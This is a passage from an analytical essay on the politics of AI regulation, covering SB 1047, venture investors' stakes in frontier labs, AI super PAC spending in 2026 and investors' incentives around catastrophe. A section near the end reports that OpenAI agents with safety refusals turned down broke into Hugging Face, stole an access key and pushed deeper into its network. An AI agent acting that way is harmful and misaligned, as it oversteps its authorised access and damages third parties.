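The bill would not have affected any open-weight model available at the time. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1, then the most powerful open-weight model, which was less than half the bill's threshold. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill did not become law, but according to a16z's later figures, most developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. Chinese models therefore did not need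 the bill to pull ahead, although it might have widened their lead.

### Would companies leave California?

Y Combinator argued that the bill would give developers a "massive incentive" to leave California, because companies elsewhere would be free of its burdens. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. To avoid the bill, a lab would therefore have had to give up its Californian customers as well as move its offices.

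Andreessen Horowitz objected in a letter that the bill never mentioned doing business in California. That was correct, and the final definitions of "person" and "developer" did not mention the state either. The firm concluded that courts would apply the law only to conduct inside California, so companies could avoid it by leaving. It also argued in the letter that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. A lawyer can make both arguments in the alternative, but the constitutional argument is weaker if the bill had less effect on companies outside California.

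The evidence that companies would move was weak. The firm noted that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, but it did not show that regulation was the cause. It also cited decisions by Apple and Meta to withhold some AI products from the European Union. Those decisions are better evidence that regulation affects companies, but not that it makes them relocate, since a lab might withhold a model from Californians, at considerable cost, without moving its engineers.

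Wiener's best example was California's 2018 privacy law, which technology companies had also said would drive them out. NVCA's own figures support him. According to its letter, more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, after that law passed. The objection that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California was weak, and the August amendments did not change that.

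### What each side's interest predicted

The simple hypothesis, that investors oppose barriers to entry and established labs favour them, predicts the investors' behaviour much better than the labs'.

| Actor | Prediction | What it did | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Oppose | Opposed it and urged founders to lobby legislators | Yes |
| Y Combinator | Oppose | Opposed it and organised founders | Yes |
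| Meta | Support, as a large developer | Opposed it | No |
| Google | Support | Raised objections | No |
| OpenAI | Support | Opposed it | No |
| Anthropic | Support | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Partly |
| Musk and xAI | Oppose, as a recent entrant | Musk supported it | No |

Meta is the easiest exception to explain because it gives its models away. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta complained about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and about standards that did not yet exist. Its interests were closer to a startup investor's than to those of a lab that sells access to its models.

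Anthropic (2024) stopped short of endorsing the bill. Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He thought the bill would affect large labs and largely exempt smaller companies. He still worried that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and that auditors might focus on the wrong things.

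Elon Musk's support for the bill is hard to explain by profit. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) notes that he backed it on X. His company xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI and had enough money to cross the bill's threshold, so the law would probably have applied to it too. Musk may have thought the law would hurt OpenAI more, but he had warned about AI's dangers long before he founded xAI, and the simpler explanation seems to be that he meant it.

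Some of the labs' staff disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) describes an open letter calling it "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Employees who own shares in a lab profit when it does, so their support is some evidence that people with money at stake can put safety first. Support from former employees who had joined a competitor is weaker evidence of this.

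### Why most of the large labs opposed it

One explanation is that the labs could accept licensing but not liability. A licence costs a predictable amount before release, while liability comes after a disaster and has no obvious limit. Liability also threatens rich companies most, since Google can pay a $500 million judgment and a startup with $50 million cannot. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that the companies feared it.

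Wiener argued that the bill added little liability because people can already sue a developer whose model harms them. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. He understated the attorney general's power, since the June text already allowed action over an imminent threat. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill added some liability, because software companies usually limit theirs by contract, and the final text cancelled any contract term that waived liability for breaking the law or shifted it to users.

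Liability was a real reason to object, especially for Meta, but it does not explain why Anthropic reacted differently. Anthropic would have faced the same penalties, yet it listed tying liability to the quality of a developer's safety plan among the bill's main benefits. OpenAI did not complain about liability in its letter opposing the bill.

In that letter, OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition differently, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It said that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision. This was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to enforcement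 by state officials. But it did not claim that the safety plan, the tests or the shutdown duty were unworkable.

A preference for federal rules is reasonable, and Anthropic shared it in theory, but the two companies differed over what to do while Congress did nothing. By the time of OpenAI's letter, asking for federal rules meant in practice having no binding rules, at least for a while. Amodei warned that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI pointed to voluntary commitments, an executive order and three bills it supported: one to give legal backing to the federal testing institute, one to widen access to computing for research, and one on AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required it to test a model or answer for the result. In 2023 Altman had asked for a federal licence, which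 would have been stricter than SB 1047, but the letter did not repeat the request.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as companies usually do when a legislature proposes to regulate them. The simplest explanation is that the bill applied almost only to the large labs. They would have paid for the audits and faced the lawsuits, while most of their smaller competitors would have paid nothing.

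This makes it hard to believe Midha's charge in June that the bill was "blatant regulatory capture". The companies that were supposed to profit from it were lobbying against it. Andreessen Horowitz itself told Wiener in August that the bill had met "open pushback" from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem", but a few pages later it warned that the perjury rule would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". It is unlikely that nearly all the large companies failed to see their own advantage.

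Anthropic is the only lab for which the charge of using regulation against rivals remains plausible. It already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and Amodei complained that some competitors still had none. The law would have cost Anthropic little and forced those competitors to adopt one. But Google and OpenAI had similar policies and opposed the bill anyway, so low compliance costs alone don't explain Anthropic's support. Anthropic's amendments also removed the proposed regulator from the bill and weakened the penalties. A company hoping to use the state against its rivals would more likely have asked for a strong regulator and harsher penalties, although the amendments also protected Anthropic from the state.

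Even if the bill hardly affected startups, investors had three other reasons to oppose it. One was open weights, since many startups depended on models that Meta released for free. Another was that a16z owned shares in OpenAI and xAI, which the bill would probably have covered, and hoped that more of its startups would grow large enough to be covered too. The third was that the bill would set a precedent for other states, as Midha predicted, and an investor can sensibly oppose a mild law because stricter ones might follow. There is nothing wrong with these reasons, but they are different from the claim that the bill would send ordinary founders to jail.

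### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had already urged Newsom to veto it and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a law for California alone might well be justified if Congress did not act. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic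 functions of a large model.

If the problem is that small models escape regulation, the obvious remedy is to regulate them too. SB 1047 would not have covered a startup that spent $5 million training a specialised biology model. Under a law based on danger instead of size, that startup might have to pay for a safety assessment. If the assessment cost $500,000, it would add 10% to the cost of training, compared with 0.5% for a $100 million model. Investors had spent months warning that the bill would burden startups, but the argument that won them the veto supports rules that would burden startups more. In his commentary on the veto, Mowshowitz put the sentence about smaller models in bold and told his readers to read it again.

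The trade groups' August alert complained that the bill was "not limited to large developers" and also that it left cheaper, more efficient models "unchecked". A legislator could address the first complaint by raising the bill's threshold or the second by abolishing it, but could not do both.

Newsom's point about high-risk settings is closer to the use-based regulation that a16z prefers. Use-based regulation might not be cheaper for startups, though. Very few of them train frontier models, but many sell software for hiring, lending or medicine, and a law aimed at risky uses would apply to them from their first customer. Investors might still prefer such a law because it would not regulate open-weight releases or the largest labs.

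Newsom was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger, but it is a reasonable first filter because the most capable general models have usually been the most expensive to train. The bill would have let officials adjust the computing threshold each year as evidence accumulated, but they could not have applied it to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" but did not say what he would have used in place of size.

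The veto also took away a possible source of cheap computing for startups. SB 1047 would have set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for startups and researchers who cannot afford commercial prices. The cluster might never have been built, since it depended on funding from the legislature, but a16z itself asks governments for cheap public computing.

Legislators did not adopt the veto message's reasoning in SB 53, the transparency law that Wiener introduced and Newsom signed in 2025. The law still covered only the largest models and reserved its main duties for the largest companies.

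## Investors' stakes in the labs and each side's political spending

Many venture firms own stakes in frontier labs, and some own stakes in several. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, already owned shares in OpenAI when both companies opposed SB 1047. Two venture investors, together with OpenAI's president and his wife, gave most of the money behind the main political network opposing strict AI rules.

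### Venture firms with shares in several labs

The table lists five times venture firms bought stakes in frontier labs. TechCrunch reported the OpenAI stake, and Reuters reported the stakes in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. xAI and Anthropic named their investors themselves.

| Lab | Date | Amount | Venture firms taking part include |
|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | April 2023 | Just over $300 million | a16z, Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital, Founders Fund |
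| xAI | May 2024 | $6 billion | a16z, Sequoia |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | a16z, Sequoia, SV Angel |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | a16z, Accel |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Founders Fund, Sequoia, General Catalyst |

Sequoia and a16z each invested in four of the five labs, and Founders Fund invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so xAI's investors now hold SpaceX shares.

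Venture firms seldom disclose how much of a lab they bought or whether they have sold any of it, so their current stakes are mostly unknown. Early stakes could be very valuable. Some firms bought OpenAI shares in 2023 at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion, and the company is now worth close to $1 trillion. OpenAI has since issued many new shares, which shrinks each earlier investor's percentage, but a $30 million purchase in 2023 could still be worth several hundred million dollars.

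### How a stake in a lab changes an investor's interest

A firm that owns part of an established lab gains if a rule keeps out the lab's competitors. Whether the firm gains overall depends on what else it owns.

Suppose a venture firm owns 0.1% of a lab worth $1 trillion and 20% of a challenger worth $10 billion. If a licensing rule raised the lab's value by 1% and cut the challenger's by 30%, the firm would gain $10 million on the lab and lose $600 million on the challenger. It would need to own 6% of the lab to break even. Venture firms usually own a much larger percentage of a young company than of a giant one, so a16z can own OpenAI shares and still lose from entry barriers.

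If a rule shifts $10 billion of value from OpenAI to Anthropic, an investor who owns 0.1% of each loses $10 million on OpenAI and gains the same amount on Anthropic. That investor has little financial reason to care which lab has to write more safety reports, but gains if newcomers can't take customers from either.

Founders Fund owns stakes in the two leading labs, so on this reasoning it should be fairly relaxed about licensing. But its co-founder Peter Thiel warned in 2025 that fear of AI and other technologies could lead to a tyrannical world government. General Catalyst has a stake in Anthropic but signed the July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's. It has many other investments that may benefit from cheap models.

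### Joe Lonsdale's position

Lonsdale co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the venture firm 8VC. At a Reuters event in Austin in September 2026, he said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic and called it the highest-performing company in the world over the past few years. He also said "what OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing right now is very dangerous". According to Open Magazine, he objected mainly to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter AI rules. He accepted that safety is a real concern.

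Moore listed Lonsdale among the backers of Leading the Future when it launched in August 2025, so Lonsdale does not object to all outside groups. His criticism also fits OpenAI badly, because the largest known donation from anyone at OpenAI went to the same group. Some OpenAI employees have given to the other side.

If Lonsdale is right that these rules would create an oligopoly, they should make his Anthropic shares more valuable. He may expect larger losses on 8VC's other companies, but outsiders can't compare the two because the size of his Anthropic stake isn't public. He may instead think Anthropic will succeed without protection, or he may simply dislike a few companies controlling policy, regardless of the effect on his investments.

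Lonsdale could have kept his shares for any of these reasons. If he sold them, somebody else would buy them and Anthropic's campaign would continue. He also risked little by criticizing the campaign, since one investor's remarks are unlikely to change Anthropic's value or American law. His conduct is therefore only modest evidence that he is sincere.

### Leading the Future

Andreessen, Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave more than 90% of the money that Leading the Future and its sister committees have disclosed. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's database of technology money in politics, lists a total of $80.8 million. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. Ron Conway, the founder of SV Angel, gave $500,000.

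Brockman's donation was personal, so it is not evidence that OpenAI as a company shares all of the network's aims. But he and a16z both own stakes in OpenAI, so the network's interests are at least partly those of an established lab, not only those of startups.

The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules, including those on consumer protection and liability. It works through one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. In October 2026 another committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who support data centres. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

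In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). This is far more than its committees have disclosed. The difference may be pledges and donations to the nonprofit, but outsiders can't check.

Its strategy comes from Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that shares a strategist with it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the approach as raising a huge sum, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and giving money to friends in both parties. The punishment can also deter others, because a state legislator who sees a colleague targeted may decide not to sponsor an AI bill.

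### Public First and Anthropic's restricted donations

The rival network, Public First, has a nonprofit parent called Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The nonprofit is linked to three super PACs: Public First, which is general; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

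Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the use of its money for election advertisements, which journalists had at first assumed it would fund. Federal law prohibits government contractors from making political contributions, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation was legal. Anthropic (2026) later said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate at any level of government.

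The restricted money could still help the network spend more on elections. A nonprofit of this type generally has to keep election work below half of its spending. If it has $40 million to spend on anything, it can put just under $20 million into elections. If a donor then adds $40 million for public education only, it can put almost all of the first $40 million into elections. Public First Action may have to keep its election work well below half, but restricted donations would still raise the amount it can spend on elections.

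The super PACs got most of their money from the nonprofit. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million, of which $15.4 million came directly from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Given Anthropic's restriction, other donors must have supplied that money, and the nonprofit doesn't have to identify them. In June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only a quarter of that had come from Anthropic.

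People at Anthropic also gave their own money to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei and about $2.2 million from five staff members, including Jan Leike, who had signed the employees' letter supporting SB 1047. Employees of Google and OpenAI contributed too, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic's stated priorities for the nonprofit were transparency rules for frontier labs, controls on chip exports, targeted regulation of biological and cyber risks, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The transparency rules would increase scrutiny of such companies, but the export controls would not.

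The size of these donations is weak evidence of how much each donor expects to gain, because all of them could afford to spend such sums on a small chance of changing the law. $40 million was less than six hours of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate. If a16z charges the usual 2% fee on the $15 billion it raised in January, it collects $300 million a year from those funds alone, six times what its founders gave to Leading the Future.

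### Meta's committees

Meta concentrates on state elections. In September 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project to support state candidates from both parties. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reports that Meta planned to invest "tens of millions" of dollars and wanted to fend off what it saw as badly drafted technology bills. Meta had already announced a committee for California. It now lists four such organisations, including Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow.

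Together they had $65 million until Meta took back $25 million shortly before the election, according to Anastasakos's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas. Meta owns data centre campuses there, and lawmakers are to debate such centres in 2027 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money given to outside groups that spent on California legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

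Meta's strategy of trying to elect state legislators who won't pass strict laws makes sense if Congress does not override state laws. This spending can protect Meta from rules on social media and children as well as AI, so it is weaker evidence of the company's views on frontier safety.

### The campaign for federal preemption

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Sacks, a venture investor, and the White House science adviser to draft a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress. In March 2026, the White House recommended in a published framework that Congress override state laws that place undue burdens on AI and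 not create a new federal AI regulator.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) calls a single national framework the industry's central demand. A venture firm may want one because broad state laws on matters like hiring or privacy burden small companies.

A large lab can easily afford the paperwork. If each of the 50 states passed a law that cost a lab $500,000 a year, the total would be $25 million, or 0.04% of Anthropic's annual revenue. A lab's bigger concern is that one state might pass a much stricter law than the others. If each state independently had a 2% chance per year of passing a law that could block a model's release, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did so in a given year. The lab would then have to withhold the model in that state or change it nationwide. With federal preemption, only Congress could pass such a law.

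OpenAI's support for preemption doesn't fit the theory that it wants to raise its rivals' costs. A confusing set of state laws with high fixed costs would hurt small competitors more than OpenAI, so a company seeking protection should welcome it. The state laws Anthropic is defending, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put their main duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors, so its opposition to preemption fits the theory less well than it first seems to.

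A venture firm that campaigns for one national rule takes a risk on who will write it. If Congress adopted strict nationwide licensing, startups would be worse off than under current state laws.

### The New York primary

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, 22% of its spending on candidates for the whole election cycle. Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million to support him, and other groups that favour AI safety brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

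Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated the sponsor of a law it disliked, but the seat went to another supporter of regulation. Public First's side had spent more than twice as much and lost. Neither network gained much from its spending, though other legislators may still have noticed that sponsoring an AI law could draw spending against them.

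The RAISE Act's revenue threshold exempts almost all of a16z's startups but not OpenAI. The attack on Bores therefore makes more sense as a defence of large labs, or as a warning to legislators considering broader laws, than as a defence of small companies from the RAISE Act.

### How much the networks spent

Published spending totals for the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. The highest, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), combines crypto and AI super PACs. Crypto accounts for about $170 million of it, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure from White's database, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

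Gage uses Transformer's tracker, which had recorded $72.3 million by November 6. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million covers only the two main networks during the primaries. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) reported that 17 committees had raised more than $237 million by June but had spent only about $54 million of it.

| Total | What it counts |
|---:|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs on Congress |
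| $237 million | Money raised by 17 committees by June 2026 |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs that Transformer had recorded by November 6 |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries |

Transformer's figures give $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for groups that want stricter rules, but White's database gives $37.6 million for Leading the Future alone, which would make the two sides roughly equal. The dates of the counts may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. By either count, the investors and their allies did not far outspend their opponents in 2026, though many people had expected them to when Leading the Future announced its first $100 million.

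### The November results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it had picked. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham against Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Published figures for this support range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million. The highest figure is the most recent and includes $2.5 million from the committee for supporters of data centres. The other two losses were House races in Montana and North Carolina, where the network also backed Republicans.

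Most of its successful candidates were running in safe seats. White describes this as a "back the winners" strategy, in which a committee gives modest sums to people who were going to win anyway, so its success rate means very little. The donations can still be useful to the donors, because a member of Congress from a safe seat has the same vote on preemption as any other member and may remember who helped. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune that AI donors "are expecting a return on that investment". Whether they get one will depend on how Congress votes over the next two years.

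Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. Its winners included Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, in California. Of the five Republicans it backed whose results Gage gives, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, defeated a Republican backed by Public First.

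The results followed candidates' party much more closely than their positions on AI policy. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the swing hurt the Republicans each network backed. If Leading the Future had supported the Democrats in its three competitive races, it might have claimed three victories even if its spending had changed no votes.

Two groups more hostile to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had the most impressive record of the election. They opposed ten candidates between them, including one whom both opposed, and all ten lost. But nine of the ten were Republicans, whose defeats a Democratic wave could explain. It can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but a single race is too little to show that the advertisements worked.

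Comparing similar candidates in the same party, some with AI money behind them and some without, would give better evidence. Even this would be difficult, because committees choose whom to support partly by their chances of winning. By Sledge's count in late October, the AI super PACs had also put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, where it might have mattered.

Voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of this concerned electricity bills, water and jobs, so the results don't show how voters view safety testing. But they do make it harder for any politician to be seen taking the industry's money. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

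Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and said it was looking ahead to 2028. The preemption it wants has become riskier to pursue, because a Democratic Congress might agree to override state laws only in return for stricter federal ones, which Trump could veto. Wiener, whose state bill a16z and OpenAI helped to defeat in 2024, will have a vote on any such deal.

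## What investors stand to lose in an AI catastrophe

Investors have a lot to lose in an AI disaster, but the possible losses affect their decisions very differently. A disaster could wipe out the money they put into a lab, reduce the value of everything else they own, or kill them and their families. A smaller disaster might only turn the public against AI and lead to harsh rules. People who trust AI investors on safety sometimes argue that nobody would fund a technology that might bankrupt or kill them, but this argument lumps these different losses together.

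### The money invested

Limited liability caps an investor's direct loss at the amount invested. If a fund puts $100 million into a lab and the lab causes $10 billion of damage, the fund loses at most $100 million. If the fund's managers contributed the median 1.7% of that money, they would lose $1.7 million of their own, plus the carry they had hoped to earn.

Without limited liability, any one company could ruin a pension fund that holds small stakes in thousands of them, and few people would buy shares. But if a company can't pay for all the damage it does, its victims or taxpayers bear the rest.

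In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects a company's behaviour. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything a court might order it to pay. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one, because either takes everything. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility might build the plant when it shouldn't, and might spend too little on making it safe.

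Suppose a company can spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, five times its cost. But a company with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so the safeguard saves it just $5 million a year. The company would need $2 billion in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

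That example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts counted the safeguard as proper care, buying it would eliminate the company's liability risk, and the safeguard would pay for itself for a company with $1 billion in assets. SB 1047's final "reasonable care" standard was a negligence rule.

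Insurance can also help, because insurers can charge careless companies more. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If a person with $30,000 in assets insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Insurers also need to know how careful their customers are, and checking whether a lab's engineers watch their AI agents closely is much harder than checking whether a building has sprinklers.

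Shavell (2005) considers another remedy, requiring anyone who takes on a dangerous activity to hold a minimum amount of assets. In AI, a $2 billion minimum for frontier developers would make no difference to Anthropic but would exclude most startups, however careful they were. Venture investors therefore have a stronger commercial reason to oppose this remedy than to oppose a negligence rule. An asset minimum would also do little about the worst disasters, since no company could pay for damage on the scale of the world economy.

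### A good bet for a fund and a bad one for society

Suppose a fund invests $100 million in a lab. If all goes well, the stake will be worth $300 million, and society will gain $1 trillion from the lab's technology. If there is a catastrophe, the stake will be worth nothing, and society will lose $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

| Chance of catastrophe | Fund's expected profit | Society's expected gain or loss |
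|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | $199 million | Gain of $495 billion |
| 1% | $197 million | Loss of $10 billion |
| 5% | $185 million | Loss of $4 trillion |
| 30% | $110 million | Loss of $29 trillion |
| 70% | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $70 trillion |

Society should refuse the project once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 1%, but the fund expects to make money until the chance reaches 67%. Even if the fund requires an expected doubling of its money, it will go ahead at any risk up to 33%.

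Making the lab liable for the damage would not change the fund's figures, because the fund already loses its whole stake in a catastrophe. The figures for society are guesses, but even large changes to them would not close the gap between the two thresholds. If success were worth $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, society should still refuse once the risk reached about 9%.

None of this requires the investors to be reckless or dishonest. A fund manager who believed the risk was 5% could recommend the project and still be doing the job the limited partners pay for.

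### Character.AI: investors who left before the lawsuits

Investors can also sell before the damage becomes clear. Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters and other companions. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In August 2024 Google hired the founders, licensed the company's models and bought out the venture investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, according to *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (Axios, 2024). Investors in the 2023 round therefore made roughly two and a half times their money in under two years.

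A 14-year-old user in Florida had killed himself in February 2024. His mother sued in October, two months after the buyout. Later, other families sued, and Pennsylvania sued over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. An earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and investors, who said that "the litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great, according to a court declaration by the company's banker described in Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's technology. In December a bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the continuing business, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

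Together, the licence and the cash bid come to less than 2% of the valuation at which Google bought out the investors. Pennsylvania and Kentucky are among the largest unsecured creditors, who are paid only after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs. Any victims who win damages and have no other defendant to collect from would also be unsecured creditors.

The timing does not show that Andreessen Horowitz foresaw the lawsuits. Axios attributed the Google deal to the founders' reluctance to keep raising billions of dollars to train models, and reported that one of the firm's partners would stay on the board during the transition. The lawsuits were also not the only cause of the bankruptcy. Koebler reports that, according to the company's filings, its business would have been unsustainable even without them.

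The case also shows how liability can reach investors. An investor trying to sell a large stake in 2025 would have found that the lawsuits had driven buyers away. Investors in the next companion chatbot therefore have a reason to ask about safety if they expect lawsuits before they sell.

### Hugging Face and the rest of the portfolio

An investor with many holdings may own part of a company that a lab damages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The venture firm Sequoia had bought shares in Hugging Face in 2022 and in OpenAI in 2023, so if it had kept both stakes, it owned part of both companies at the time of the break-in.

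The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that the models were in an internal test with their safety refusals turned down, and that an agent stole an access key and used it to get further into the network. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release a full record of what the agents did and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. By late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither, and Hugging Face had not sued.

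An investor who owned 1% of both OpenAI and Hugging Face would lose $1 million and gain $1 million if OpenAI paid Hugging Face $100 million. That investor would have little reason to care which company paid for the damage, but good reason to want OpenAI to prevent another break-in.

OpenAI, worth close to $1 trillion, could easily pay a $100 million judgment, but nobody had made it pay. Forlini (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company. A later lawsuit argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and asks a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the lawsuit is without merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

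Estimates collected by Forlini put the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach at $4 million to $15 million, though this may have come from its existing research budget. The company's planned stock-market listing gave it a much stronger reason to respond well. If the breach lowered the company's value by 1%, shareholders would lose about $10 billion, a hundred times what Delangue asked for. Investors' money therefore encourages caution about accidents that are visible and that the company survives.

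### Investors who own a little of everything

The argument that investors have too much to lose is strongest for large pension funds and other investors who own a small part of nearly every company, sometimes called universal owners. If a lab damages the rest of the economy, their other shares lose value.

Suppose a pension fund has $200 billion spread across the economy and a $100 million stake in the lab from the worked example. Success raises the value of its other assets by 0.5%, or $1 billion, and a catastrophe halves them. The fund should refuse the project once the risk exceeds about 1.2%, close to society's threshold of 1%. The thresholds are close because the example assumes that the fund's other assets gain and lose in the same proportion as society does, which might not be true of a real portfolio.

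Such owners still don't bear every loss, because their accounts leave out deaths and harm to people who own no shares. They may also have little control over the investments. A pension fund that invests through a venture fund lets the managers choose the companies. It can object when the managers raise their next fund, but by then an AI lab may already have the money.

So the limited partners may benefit from stricter AI rules than the managers who invest for them would choose. If a safety rule lowered the value of the $100 million stake by 10%, the pension fund would lose $10 million. It would recover that amount if the rule reduced the chance of the catastrophe by one in 10,000. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 will probably bring it more shareholders like the pension fund, since index funds buy shares in most large listed companies.

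### Why fear of death is a weak restraint

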